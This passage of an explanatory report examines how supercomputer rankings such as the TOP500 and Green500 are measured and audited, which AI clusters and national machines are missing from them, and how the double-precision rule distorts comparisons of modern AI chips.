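In slides for a Green500 session, the EE HPC Working Group (2014) summarized the problem as "Which 64th of the machine?" It also reported results for SuperMUC, a German supercomputer. The Level 1 result was 1,055 million operations per second per watt. A Level 2 measurement that included the network gave 1,011, and another that covered more than an eighth of the machine gave 994, about 6% below the Level 1 result. The levels differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the choice of nodes.

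Scogland and colleagues recommended measuring power throughout the calculation, on at least 16 nodes or 10% of the machine, whichever was larger. The working group adopted these recommendations for both the Green500 and the TOP500, although the minimum in the 2021 rules is 15 nodes.

Better rules only help if sites measure their power. In November 2014, 233 of the 267 power figures submitted to the Green500 were estimates derived from other numbers, and only six came from measurements above Level 1. Bates and colleagues counted 182 measured and 318 derived figures among the 500 entries in June 2021. Only 14 entries met Level 3. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre thought Level 3 was no harder than the other levels, but Fujitsu's Numazu plant found its demands on infrastructure too great.

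### Audited database tests

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), a non-profit with member companies, is stricter. One of its database tests, TPC-C, simulates a wholesale supplier whose staff enter orders, record payments and check stock. The main score is the number of new orders the system processes per minute, and the test's sponsor must publish it with the price per unit of performance.

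A TPC-C result can't be published until an independent auditor certified by the council has checked it. Under TPC (2024) policies, a new auditor normally passes a written exam, works as an apprentice to an existing auditor and is interviewed by a board of five members' representatives before the council votes. To count as independent under the TPC-C specification, the auditor's firm can't gain anything from the result except its fee, have advised on performance for the same test, or have financial ties to the sponsor or any supplier of the tested parts.

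The sponsor still chooses the auditor from TPC's list, negotiates the fee and pays it directly. This gives auditors who want more work some reason to keep sponsors happy, as in company audits. The sponsor also pays TPC a filing fee, which for tests of this class is $1,250 for members and $2,500 for non-members.

The auditor checks the programs, the hardware, the prices and the way the sponsor ran the test. For example, the checklist requires that between 0.9% and 1.1% of new orders fail because of an invalid item number, to simulate mistakes made by real staff. The auditor also confirms that any processors listed as disabled did not contribute to the score, and decides whether to visit the test site.

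The sponsor then publishes a full disclosure report, with enough detail for another member to recreate the result. For example, the *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (2026) describes a test of the Goldilocks database by TTA, a South Korean technology association. The system handled 101,552 new orders per minute over seven hours, with 80,000 simulated users. TTA lists the program files, the database settings and the price of each main item, including an 85% discount on the two servers. In a signed letter included in the report, the auditor, Doug Johnson of InfoSizing, gives his opinion that the results complied with the rules and lists 14 points he examined with special attention.

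Even this process relies partly on trust. The sponsor must vouch for the information it discloses, and the council tells auditors to concentrate on the test method instead of verifying every statement. TPC says the audit "does not guarantee compliance". Members, many of them the sponsor's competitors, can therefore examine each result after publication and challenge it during a review period. MLPerf, a set of AI benchmarks, also uses review by other participants. A TPC sponsor can't avoid review by withdrawing a result early. If the council finds that a result breaks the rules, it removes it from its list unless the deviation is insignificant. It can also fine members for major violations of its policies, usually $500 to $2,000.

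### Checked but not audited

The TOP500's compilers compare sources, ask a sample of sites to confirm their entries and can investigate any result they doubt. These checks are not an audit, because nobody independent has to examine each run and sign an opinion on it before publication. Readers can't examine the runs themselves, because a published entry does not include the program or the full output.

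This has been enough for a ranking partly because a large lie would be hard to hide. No valid run can exceed the machine's Rpeak, and other machines with the same chips show what share of Rpeak is normal. The comparison is less useful for a machine with a new type of processor. It also wouldn't expose an exaggeration of a few per cent, but one that small would usually move a machine only a few places.

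Buyers also have a better source than the list, because they can run HPL on their own machine when it arrives and would notice if the manufacturer had published a much higher figure. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) notes that some centres run the test on new systems but never submit the result. TPC results affect sales more directly, since they combine speed with price and let customers compare competing products. Both the sponsors and their rivals therefore have a reason to pay for closer scrutiny.

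Few disputes over the TOP500's figures are known, but that doesn't mean the figures are all correct, since errors are less likely to come to light without audits. The Green500 shows that some submitters will use whatever freedom the rules allow. The TOP500 has been protected because mistakes do little harm and because HPL leaves submitters less choice by requiring the speed to come from the complete calculation.

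The checks also depend on submitters wanting a high score. An owner who wanted a low one could solve too few equations or leave HPL untuned, and the run would still pass the residual test. Submitters competing for prestige have no reason to do this, but a law that imposed duties on owners of machines above a certain speed would create one.

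## Which machines are missing from the list, and why?

Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary, and the owners of most of the largest computers built for AI have never submitted them. Several very fast Chinese machines are also missing, as are those of an American university centre that chose not to compete. The owners have different reasons for staying out, so a new list designed for AI clusters might attract only some of them.

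### The November 2026 list

According to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), the 500 machines had a combined Rmax of 19.57 exaflop/s, 4.4% more than in June. The five fastest account for 38% of that total, and LineShine alone for 11%. The slowest machine reached 2.857 petaflop/s, up from 2.662 in June. The United States had 163 systems and China had 18, which put China seventh by number of systems, according to Xinhua.

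Only 27 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the lowest number ever "by a wide margin", according to TOP500 (2026). The Next Platform counted 45 a year earlier. The fastest newcomer, HANGANG, at a public research institute in South Korea, entered in 12th place with 342.6 petaflop/s.

The organisers think growth has moved elsewhere. According to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), they told the magazine Network World that more and more new hardware is going into "AI factories", large data centres that train and run AI models.

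Low turnover alone doesn't prove this. TOP500 (2020) announced the previous record low in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The Next Platform blamed the weak list of November 2025 partly on the normal cycle of upgrades and funding. The growth rates are better evidence. The list's total rose from 2.43 exaflop/s in November 2020 to 19.57 six years later, or about 42% a year. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. They could measure this only because they didn't rely on owners to submit results.

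### Counting AI clusters from outside

According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found systems for their dataset by running automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster". They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out system names from the articles. They added systems from the TOP500, the MLPerf benchmarks and companies that rent out chips, then searched by hand for each system's chips, owner, location and starting date.

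To qualify, a system needed at least 1% of the speed of the largest one known when it began operating. This rule yielded 501 systems from 2019 to 2025 and 225 from earlier years. The researchers calculated growth rates from only the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

They calculated each system's speed by multiplying the number of chips by the advertised peak of each chip. For example, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips with a 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s each, which gives 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. They estimated power in a similar way:

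power = rated power per chip × number of chips × 1.82 × building overhead

The factor of 1.82 covers the network and the other equipment in the servers. With 700 watts per chip and an overhead factor of 1.14 for cooling and the rest of the building, Colossus would need about 290 megawatts, close to the 300 that Pilz and colleagues published. When the researchers know a site's power supply but not its chips, they sometimes use the power to estimate its speed.

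To find out how much they had missed, they compared their totals with estimates of chip production and sales. Their overall coverage of 10–20% conceals large differences:

| Chips or owner | Estimated share in the dataset, early 2025 |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300X | 18% |
| NVIDIA A100 | 12% |
| Google's own AI chips (TPUs) | less than 4% |
| NVIDIA chips designed for sale in China | about 2% |
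| Meta | 43% |
| Microsoft | 20% |
| Amazon's cloud division | 10% |
| Apple | 0% |

Coverage is better for the machines that interest regulators most. Even so, the dataset, which is based on public announcements, includes only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs that Epoch AI knew of.

Companies' share of the total speed in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Some of that increase could reflect more publicity rather than more hardware. But the TOP500 was one of Pilz and colleagues' main sources, and it covers public machines much better than company ones, so 80% may well be too low. The researchers, however, consider the distribution broadly representative.

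The dataset also differs from the TOP500 in geography. The United States had about 75% of the speed in the dataset and China 15%, while Japan and Germany had only small shares. On the TOP500 of June 2026, Japan had the second-most machines and Germany the third-most.

Epoch AI now also tracks the largest AI data centres, using satellite images and permits. It gives their capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one NVIDIA H100 chip. The table shows the successive records in this data, starting with Colossus, which Epoch AI now calls Colossus 1.

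| Date of record | Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
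| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |

The record rose 7.6-fold in just under 21 months, so it doubled about every seven months. The TOP500's fastest machine had the same speed in November 2026 as in June.

Epoch AI's entries after May 2026 are projections. In them, Prometheus and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, each reach about a million H100-equivalents by the start of November. The figures for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site, differ between versions of Epoch AI's pages. One version gives an estimate of 560,000 H100-equivalents for April 2026 and a projection of 1.1 million for July.

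These figures are for whole sites, and a site can contain more than one cluster. Some of its chips may also be used to answer users' questions while others are used to train models. A site's capacity is therefore an upper limit on the size of any single training cluster there.

翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the AI chips in use worldwide total more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and that five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025. The largest site in the table would hold roughly 5% of the total.

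We can roughly compare Colossus with the TOP500 machines because it used H100s and the closely related H200s. Each chip has a 64-bit peak of about 67 teraflop/s, so 200,000 of them have a combined peak of about 13.4 exaflop/s. If Colossus had reached half of that on HPL, it would have been three times as fast as LineShine and about a third as fast as all 500 listed machines together. This comparison is less reliable for newer sites, because the designers of many of their chips gave up 64-bit speed for faster low-precision arithmetic.

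Much smaller clusters are missing too. The minimum size for Epoch AI's dataset is now 1,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 1,000 actual H100s, again running at half its 64-bit peak, would reach about 33 petaflop/s, more than the 22.74 petaflop/s needed for 100th place on the TOP500.

### Why companies stay away

Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that most large cloud companies choose not to compete. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist at the University of California, told Reuters that if they did, LineShine "would not crack the top five".

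Some private clusters may be missing because running HPL takes up expensive machine time. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, calls it a distraction for their owners. Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware in early 2025. If that hardware stays useful for four years, each hour costs about $200,000, before electricity and staff. A run as long as LineShine's, about four and a half hours, would use about $900,000 of machine time, and engineers would need trial runs first to find good settings.

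But $900,000 is only about 0.01% of the price of the hardware, and the owner of a new cluster has to test it anyway. Some centres run HPL on a new system but never submit the result. Submitting it would cost them almost nothing, so the value of machine time can't explain why they keep it private, though it may explain why a company doesn't spend weeks tuning HPL.

Secrecy towards competitors is a better explanation in such cases. A rival could use the hardware details in a TOP500 entry to estimate how soon the owner could train a model of a given size.

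Companies do often announce how many chips they have bought, which is how Pilz and colleagues found many of their systems. But they choose the date, the figure and the level of detail, whereas a list collects the same facts from everyone at the same time. Meta's 43% coverage in the dataset suggests that it has published far more than Google, which keeps its TPUs in its own data centres and says little about where they are.

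Although Google stays off the list, Epoch AI's data-centre records include more than a dozen of its sites. One, at Pryor, Oklahoma, had an estimated 310,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026. Companies that stay off a list can still withhold exact figures, but they can no longer expect outsiders to overlook a building of that size.

AI companies also gain little from running the test. A high HPL score shows that a machine is fast in 64-bit arithmetic, which their customers rarely need. A low-precision score might interest them more, but the companies would still want secrecy.

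### Eagle

Microsoft has entered Eagle, one of its large AI machines, which is part of its Azure cloud service and combines Intel processors with H100 chips. Eagle ranked seventh in June 2026 with 561.2 petaflop/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and the top ten did not change in November. It is only two places above Japan's Fugaku, although it is far faster at the low precision that AI uses.

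Microsoft probably entered Eagle as an advertisement, because it rents computers to scientists and engineers, who know what an HPL score means. The same motive could apply to CTyun HPC, a new entry in November 2026 from China Telecom's cloud service, which offers supercomputing to customers. Private ownership alone doesn't keep a machine off the list. The Italian energy firm Eni has the sixth and eighth places, and SoftBank's CHIE-4 is in the top 25.

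The TOP500 also left out nearly all of Microsoft's computing capacity as of October 2025. Eagle, which is listed, has about 14,400 H100s, while Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which is not, had 370,000 H100-equivalents by then, about 26 times as many. The rules don't require owners to enter every machine, so Microsoft broke none by submitting Eagle and leaving out its larger sites.

### Blue Waters

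The best-known machine withheld from the list is Blue Waters, a Cray supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. It entered full service in 2013 with a theoretical peak of about 13 petaflop/s, probably enough for a place in the top ten, but NCSA, a public institution with no competitors to hide it from, decided not to submit it.

HPCwire reported that NCSA preferred to focus on the performance of real applications. In November 2025, The Next Platform still named NCSA among the institutions that boycott the list.

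Blue Waters' specifications were public, so an outside researcher could have added it to a dataset without NCSA's help. The entry would have listed its theoretical peak speed rather than a measured one.

NCSA objected to the choice of test, so it might have joined a list that used a better one. Most AI companies have less reason to want a more suitable test, because it would reveal more about what their clusters can do.

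### Classified machines

Secret work does not necessarily keep a machine off the TOP500. The US government uses El Capitan to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons, yet the machine has ranked first or second since it entered the list. CDRinfo describes two earlier machines at the same laboratory, Sierra for classified work and Lassen for unclassified work, and both were on the list in 2019.

A government that wants to advertise its computing capacity can publish a machine's HPL score without giving away secrets. HPL solves random equations, so an adversary can learn from the score how fast the machine is but nothing about the weapons calculations it runs.

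An intelligence agency may want to keep its computers off any public list, since their speed could indicate which codes it can attack or how much data it can search. Outsiders can't tell how many machines are missing for this reason, and purchase announcements and published research are unlikely to reveal them.

### China's withdrawal

China first took the top place in 2010, then competed for it with the United States and Japan. By November 2019 it had almost twice as many machines on the list as the United States. The table combines figures from CDRinfo for the November 2019 list, the OECD for 2022, *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and Xinhua for November 2026.

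| List | Chinese machines | American machines |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 |
| November 2022 | 162 | 127 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 162 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

The number of Chinese machines fell gradually because a machine can stay on the list for years after its owner submits it, until faster ones push it off. Between June and November 2026 the Chinese total dropped by 12, although at least one new Chinese machine entered, so at least 13 of the 27 machines that left the list were Chinese.

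Reports differ on when China stopped submitting machines to the TOP500. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says China's fastest systems stopped appearing around 2021, while Reuters says submissions ended in 2023. Both could be right if Chinese centres withheld their leading machines first and the others later.

The withdrawal followed American sanctions. The United States had put the manufacturer Sugon and the supercomputing centre in Wuxi, home of the Sunway machines, on its entity list. The list restricts sales of American technology to the organisations on it. According to Tom's Hardware, Jack Dongarra has long said that scientists in China lacked permission to submit their machines to the TOP500, and that the aim was to avoid American attention.

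American officials could use the details in a TOP500 entry, such as the manufacturer and the processor, to decide which organisations to sanction next or to identify which foreign parts China still depended on. This explanation for the missing Chinese machines is plausible, but the evidence is mainly Dongarra's accounts of private conversations.

Published research suggests that China probably had new machines worth entering. Two large systems, Tianhe-3 and OceanLight (the successor to an earlier Sunway machine), appeared in papers competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for achievements in supercomputing, but not on the TOP500. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported in November 2025 that China was known to have several machines of about one exaflop/s but no longer took part.

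The scientists had a reason to publish even when the centres did not, because they could hardly compete for the prize without describing their work. Their papers revealed that the machines existed but did not provide a comparable HPL result for each one, so the TOP500's compilers could not simply add them to the list.

### China's return

LineShine entered the list in first place in June 2026. Addison Snell, who heads the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters he was surprised that China had submitted the machine and wanted recognition, but not surprised by its speed.

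Tom's Hardware suggests two reasons why this machine was safer to reveal than its predecessors. It contains only Chinese-designed processors, so the United States could not disable the project by cutting off Western parts. Its builders also reportedly used no public money, which would make the disclosure less politically sensitive. Goodrich told Reuters that China hoped the entry would persuade the world that export controls were useless.

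These explanations are compatible, and none comes from the people who made the decision. The centre in Shenzhen did not immediately respond to Reuters.

LineShine's entry also left out important information. The centre has not named the company that designed its LX2 processor. Jon Peddie Research, a market analysis firm, attributes it to Huawei, but nobody has confirmed this or identified the factory that made the chip. The factory may matter more than the speed to anyone studying the effect of export controls, because the controls are meant to prevent China from making advanced chips. China could therefore gain the prestige of first place while withholding the details most useful to American officials.

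China has only partly returned to the list. TOP500 says no other big Chinese system was reported for November 2026. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still missing. The new CTyun HPC entry is interesting mainly because it uses processors from Hygon, whose chips had last entered the list in 2018, and accelerators from MetaX, another Chinese company.

### Why Epoch AI hides Chinese names

Outside researchers can count machines without their owners' consent, but they still need sources. Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese systems in its dataset of clusters and rounds their figures to one significant digit, so a cluster with 14,000 chips would appear as 10,000. Trusted researchers can ask for the full data.

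Epoch AI took this step after reports that Chinese organisations had become less open because American think tanks were drawing more attention to them. It wanted to protect its public sources and make owners less likely to remove information. Owners who find their cluster in a foreign database can delete the web page that described it, and may publish less about the next one.

There is limited evidence that this has already happened. Pilz and colleagues say in an appendix that Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but that this had not affected their coverage. Their coverage of Chinese systems was already poor, though, so a further loss could be hard to detect. Epoch AI's decision shows that people who compile such data take the risk seriously enough to make the data less useful.

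Without the names, other researchers can't check a Chinese entry against its source, notice that two entries describe the same machine, or follow one cluster through several upgrades. Rounding hides small differences between systems. It affects national totals less, because some figures round up and others down.

Epoch AI does name a Chinese site, Alibaba's Zhangbei, in its data-centre records, and estimates that it had 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. Satellite images may explain the different treatment, since an owner can delete a web page much more easily than hide a large building. But the images don't show which chips are inside, so researchers still need permits, company statements or other documents to estimate a site's speed. If publicity causes those documents to disappear, outside estimates will become less accurate unless governments require owners to report.

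## What does the double-precision rule do to AI machines?

The TOP500 counts only 64-bit arithmetic, but AI chip designers have been cutting 64-bit speed to make room for lower precision. If an owner entered a large AI cluster, its rank would depend heavily on which chips it contained. A cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA B200 chips could take first place, while the same number of newer B300 chips would not reach the top ten.

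### Why simulations use 64 bits

A physical simulation divides space into cells and time into short steps. Each step starts from the results of the one before, so an early rounding error stays in the calculation.

Suppose one cell of a climate model is at 300 kelvin and should warm by 0.00001 kelvin per step, or one kelvin over 100,000 steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number above 300 that the computer can store is about 300.00003. The correct sum, 300.00001, is closer to 300, so the computer rounds it to 300 at every step and the cell never warms. In BF16, the next number above 300 is 302. In FP64, the gap is less than a trillionth of a kelvin, so the cell warms as it should.

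Some systems of equations magnify small errors in their input, and the condition number measures by how much. If it is 10^10, the answer can lose about ten decimal digits of accuracy. FP64 starts with nearly 16 digits, which leaves about six, while a 32-bit format starts with about seven and may have none left. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) warn in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* that even FP64 results can't be trusted when the condition number reaches 10^17.

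Many programs could use fewer bits in some steps, but the programmers would have to find out which steps, test the new version, and perhaps repeat the work for each new problem. They can usually skip that analysis with 64 bits, which helps explain why FP64 became the default in science.

### Why training needs fewer

Training a neural network also repeats a calculation many times, but each small correction to its weights (the network's adjustable numbers) is inexact even before rounding. If rounding moves a weight the wrong way, later batches of examples tend to move it back. The climate model has no such data to correct a wrong temperature.

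Low precision still causes trouble in some parts of training. If a weight is 1, the next number up in BF16 is about 1.008, so a correction of 0.001 is rounded away, just as the warming was. Developers therefore usually add up the corrections in a 32-bit copy of the weights and use low precision for the matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation.

Different parts of training also need different formats. Dongarra explains in his slides for a 2025 conference, *High-Performance Computing and Responsibly Reckless Algorithms*, that running examples through the network needs more precision, while the gradients, from which the program calculates its corrections, need a wider range. FP8 therefore has a second version, E5M2, which has one fraction bit fewer than E4M3 but can store numbers up to 57,344 instead of 448.

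FP4 has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit. Apart from the sign, it can store only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so π is rounded to 3. The format is usable because small groups of numbers share a scaling factor, which the chip stores separately. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet for Rubin, its newest AI chip, lists a 4-bit speed specifically for training.

### How designers gave up 64-bit speed

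Modern AI chips do most of their arithmetic in matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. These units multiply small blocks of numbers in a single operation. Chip designers have to decide how much of the units' circuitry to devote to each number format.

For several generations, NVIDIA made its chips faster in all the number formats together. Dongarra's slides show speeds for solving a system of about 32,000 equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The V100 reached 6.6 teraflop/s, the A100 16.8, and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, 42.6.

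Peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic fell from 67 teraflop/s on the H200 to about 40 on the B200, while peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose from 989 to 2,250 teraflop/s. The H200 reaches 67 with its matrix units, which do 64-bit arithmetic twice as fast as its ordinary units. On the B200, both kinds of unit reach about 40.

NVIDIA then cut 64-bit performance much further with the B300. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026), this chip has the same architecture as the B200, but with matrix units rebalanced to favour 4-bit arithmetic. Its 64-bit peak is only about 1.2 teraflop/s.

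AMD has also given up 64-bit speed for AI performance. Its MI355X, launched in June 2025, has half the 64-bit matrix speed of the MI300X but is 1.9 times as fast in 8 and 16 bits, according to Wccftech. The German technology site heise online titled its article *AMD sacrifices classic computing power for AI in the Instinct MI350X/MI355X*. The MI455X followed in July 2026 with a 64-bit peak of just 5 teraflop/s.

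The table compares the chips' dense peaks. For lower-precision formats, vendors often advertise a speed "with sparsity", which is usually twice as high. That speed applies only if half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern, so that the chip can skip them. The figures come from NVIDIA's H100 datasheet, its specifications for boards with eight B200s or B300s, its Rubin datasheet, and AMD's product pages for the MI355X and MI455X.

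| Chip | FP64 (teraflop/s) | 16-bit (petaflop/s) | FP8 (petaflop/s) | FP4 (petaflop/s) | FP8 speed ÷ FP64 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 67 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 30 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 37 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 120 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3,600 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 530 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 2.5 | 5 | 10.1 | 64 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 5 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 4,000 |

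NVIDIA advertises 72 petaflop/s in FP8 for a board of eight B200s, or 9 petaflop/s per chip. Halving that to remove the effect of sparsity gives 4.5 petaflop/s. Speeds vary slightly with the version of the chip. NVIDIA's GB300, which combines B300-generation GPUs with ordinary processors, has 100 teraflop/s of FP64 across 72 GPUs, or about 1.4 teraflop/s each.

The B300 is 50% faster than the B200 in 4-bit arithmetic but no faster in 8-bit or 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. NVIDIA also cut the speed of 8-bit integer arithmetic, from 72 quadrillion to 3 quadrillion operations per second for a board of eight chips. A ranking based on 8-bit integer speed would therefore have penalized the B300 almost as heavily as the TOP500 does.

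Rubin regains much of the lost 64-bit speed, though its 64-bit hardware is still slower than the B200's and about half as fast as the H100's. NVIDIA's preliminary datasheet for Rubin also lists 200 teraflop/s for emulated 64-bit arithmetic.

Even specialists confuse these figures. The Lincoln AI Computing Survey's *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* lists a dense 16-bit speed of 1 petaflop/s for the H100 but a sparse one of 4.5 petaflop/s for the B200, which makes the B200 look 4.5 times as fast when the true ratio is about 2.3. Świrydowicz and colleagues use a dense 8-bit figure for the B200 but a sparse one for the B300. Early versions of Matsuoka's work gave Rubin an 8-bit speed of 4 petaflop/s instead of 17.5 because third-party tables had listed the 16-bit speed as the 8-bit one. A public list of AI clusters would have to define its speeds more carefully.

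### TPUs and Trainium

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have no hardware for 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The widest format in the companies' own specifications is 32 bits. The Lincoln AI Computing Survey lists a 16-bit speed of 2.31 petaflop/s for Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, and 0.19 petaflop/s for the first Trainium. It lists no 64-bit speed for either chip, but this is weak evidence that they lack 64-bit hardware because the survey lists none for NVIDIA's chips either.

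Google's software can imitate a 64-bit floating-point number with a pair of 32-bit ones, but the pair has only about 48 significant bits instead of 53, and each operation takes many steps. The TOP500's rules don't currently allow this kind of substitute.

HPL could still run on a TPU or Trainium cluster because each server also contains ordinary processors with 64-bit units. The operator would run it on those and leave the AI chips idle. The score would be valid but would measure the least important part of the machine.

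Some of the world's largest AI sites would be in this position. Amazon built its New Carlisle site around Trainium chips, and Google's site at Pryor relies largely on TPUs. If their owners entered them in the TOP500, the sites could rank below much smaller machines.

### 100,000 B200s and 100,000 B300s

The B200 and B300 show the effect of the rule most clearly because the two chips are otherwise so similar. Assume that HPL reaches 70% of a cluster's theoretical maximum. This is a reasonable share for a GPU machine: in Dongarra's table of the June 2025 top ten, Microsoft's Eagle, built with H100s, reached 66%, and the Swiss machine Alps, with similar NVIDIA chips, reached 76%. Taking the rounded speeds of 40 and 1.2 teraflop/s per chip, the scores would be

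100,000 B200s: 100,000 × 40 teraflop/s × 0.70 = 2.8 exaflop/s

100,000 B300s: 100,000 × 1.2 teraflop/s × 0.70 = 0.084 exaflop/s

The B200 cluster would have ranked first in November 2026, ahead of LineShine at 2.198 exaflop/s, and would have needed only 55% efficiency to do so. At the 37 teraflop/s per chip that NVIDIA lists for its eight-chip boards, the cluster would have scored 2.6 exaflop/s and still ranked first.

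The B300 cluster would score 84 petaflop/s. According to ServerNews, 27 machines on the November list reached at least 100 petaflop/s, and the machine in 50th place reached 55.81 petaflop/s. The B300 cluster would therefore have ranked between 28th and 50th. Better tuning would not help much, since the cluster would reach only 120 petaflop/s even at 100% efficiency.

For AI, however, the B300 cluster is stronger. It matches the B200 cluster in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic and is 50% faster in 4-bit. It also has about 50% more memory and twice the network bandwidth. NVIDIA says the B300 is twice as fast at attention, the step in which a language model computes how the words in a text relate to one another. Replacing every B200 with a B300 would make the cluster better for AI but reduce its HPL score by 97%.

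The calculation leaves out the CPUs. They hardly matter in a B200 cluster, but they matter a lot in a GB300 rack because its GPUs are so slow in FP64. The rack has 72 GPUs and 36 NVIDIA Grace CPUs, which have 2,592 cores in total. Each core can do 16 FP64 operations per cycle. If the cores run at 3.1 billion cycles per second, as the Grace CPUs in Alps do, their combined peak is about 129 teraflop/s, more than the GPUs' 100 teraflop/s.

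If HPL used both kinds of processor at 70% efficiency, a cluster with 100,000 of these GPUs would score about 0.22 exaflop/s. That would put it in the top 25, but with less than a tenth of the B200 cluster's score. The ordinary processors would contribute more than half of that 0.22 exaflop/s, although the GPUs do nearly all of the AI work.

Older chips can score higher on HPL than newer ones. By the same calculation, 100,000 H100s would score 4.7 exaflop/s, far more than the B200s, although they have less than half the 8-bit speed. The same number of Rubin chips would score 2.3 exaflop/s without emulation, just enough for first place, despite having nearly nine times the H100s' 8-bit speed. The same number of AMD's MI455Xs would score 0.35 exaflop/s.

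The rule affects which machines can qualify for the TOP500. About 100 B200s could match the slowest machine on the November 2026 list, but it would take about 3,400 B300s if the owner ran HPL only on the GPUs.

This problem has been easy to overlook because many machines on the list still use chips with fast 64-bit units. In June 2026, TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) counted 107 systems with NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which include the H100. As owners replace these systems, the choice between chips designed for AI and chips designed for science will affect the ranking more.

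### Eagle and Fugaku

Two machines already in the top ten show a milder version of the same effect. In June 2026, Eagle had an Rmax of 561 petaflop/s and Japan's Fugaku had 442, so Eagle was 1.27 times as fast by the TOP500's measure.

Their low-precision speeds are much further apart. Eagle has about 14,400 H100s, each with a dense 8-bit peak of 1.98 petaflop/s, for a total of 28.5 exaflop/s. Fugaku has no GPUs, but its 7,630,848 processor cores run at 2.2 GHz and can each do 256 8-bit operations per cycle, for a total of 4.3 exaop/s. Eagle is therefore 6.6 times as fast at 8-bit precision.

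This comparison is imperfect because Fugaku's 8-bit operations use integers and Eagle's use floating-point numbers. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, which both machines support, the ratio of their peak speeds is again 6.6. A real training run would reach only part of these theoretical speeds on either machine, but a difference in utilisation is unlikely to close a gap this large.

Someone who used the TOP500 to compare these machines' AI capacity would underestimate Eagle's lead by a factor of about five, even though both HPL results are accurate and both machines have ordinary 64-bit hardware.

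### Google's comparison with El Capitan

AI companies can make the opposite mistake by comparing a low-precision peak with a TOP500 score. When Google announced Ironwood in April 2025, it said that a pod of 9,216 chips had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. It gave the pod's speed as 42.5 exaflop/s and El Capitan's as 1.7.

Google compared its pod's theoretical peak in FP8, 42.5 exaflop/s, with El Capitan's measured speed in FP64 on HPL, 1.7 exaflop/s. Dongarra gives El Capitan's theoretical peak in FP64 as 2.749 exaflop/s, 1.58 times the 1.742 it had scored by then. Comparing peak with peak would have cut the pod's lead from 24-fold to about 15-fold. The remaining lead comes from comparing 8-bit operations with 64-bit ones.

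El Capitan can also do 8-bit arithmetic. It had 11,136 nodes with four AMD MI300A chips each, or 44,544 chips. AMD advertises a dense 8-bit peak of about 1.96 petaflop/s per chip, which gives 87 exaflop/s for the whole machine. That is about twice the peak of Google's pod in 8-bit arithmetic, the format Google chose.

Dongarra's slides give El Capitan a 16-bit peak of 17.6 exaflop/s, while AMD's specifications imply about 44. Google's claim would not hold even with the lower figure. The Lincoln AI Computing Survey's figure for Ironwood implies a 16-bit peak of 21.3 exaflop/s for the pod, which is 1.2 times the lower figure for El Capitan.

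Ironwood is still an impressive chip. Its peak 8-bit speed is more than twice that of an MI300A, and the pod reaches half of El Capitan's 8-bit speed with about a fifth as many chips. Google could fairly have made this 8-bit comparison. Comparing the machines in 64-bit arithmetic would be just as misleading, but in El Capitan's favour, because the TPUs have no 64-bit units.

A speed in exaflop/s therefore means little without knowing the number format, whether the figure is a measurement or a theoretical peak, and whether a peak assumes sparsity. The TOP500's rule settles these points for every machine on its list, but anyone comparing an Rmax with another figure has to check them for that figure.

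### The case for keeping 64 bits

Despite these results, the TOP500's compilers have good reasons to keep double precision, including preserving a series of comparable results that goes back to 1993. If they switched to 8 bits, Eagle's theoretical peak would rise more than 30-fold without any new chips.

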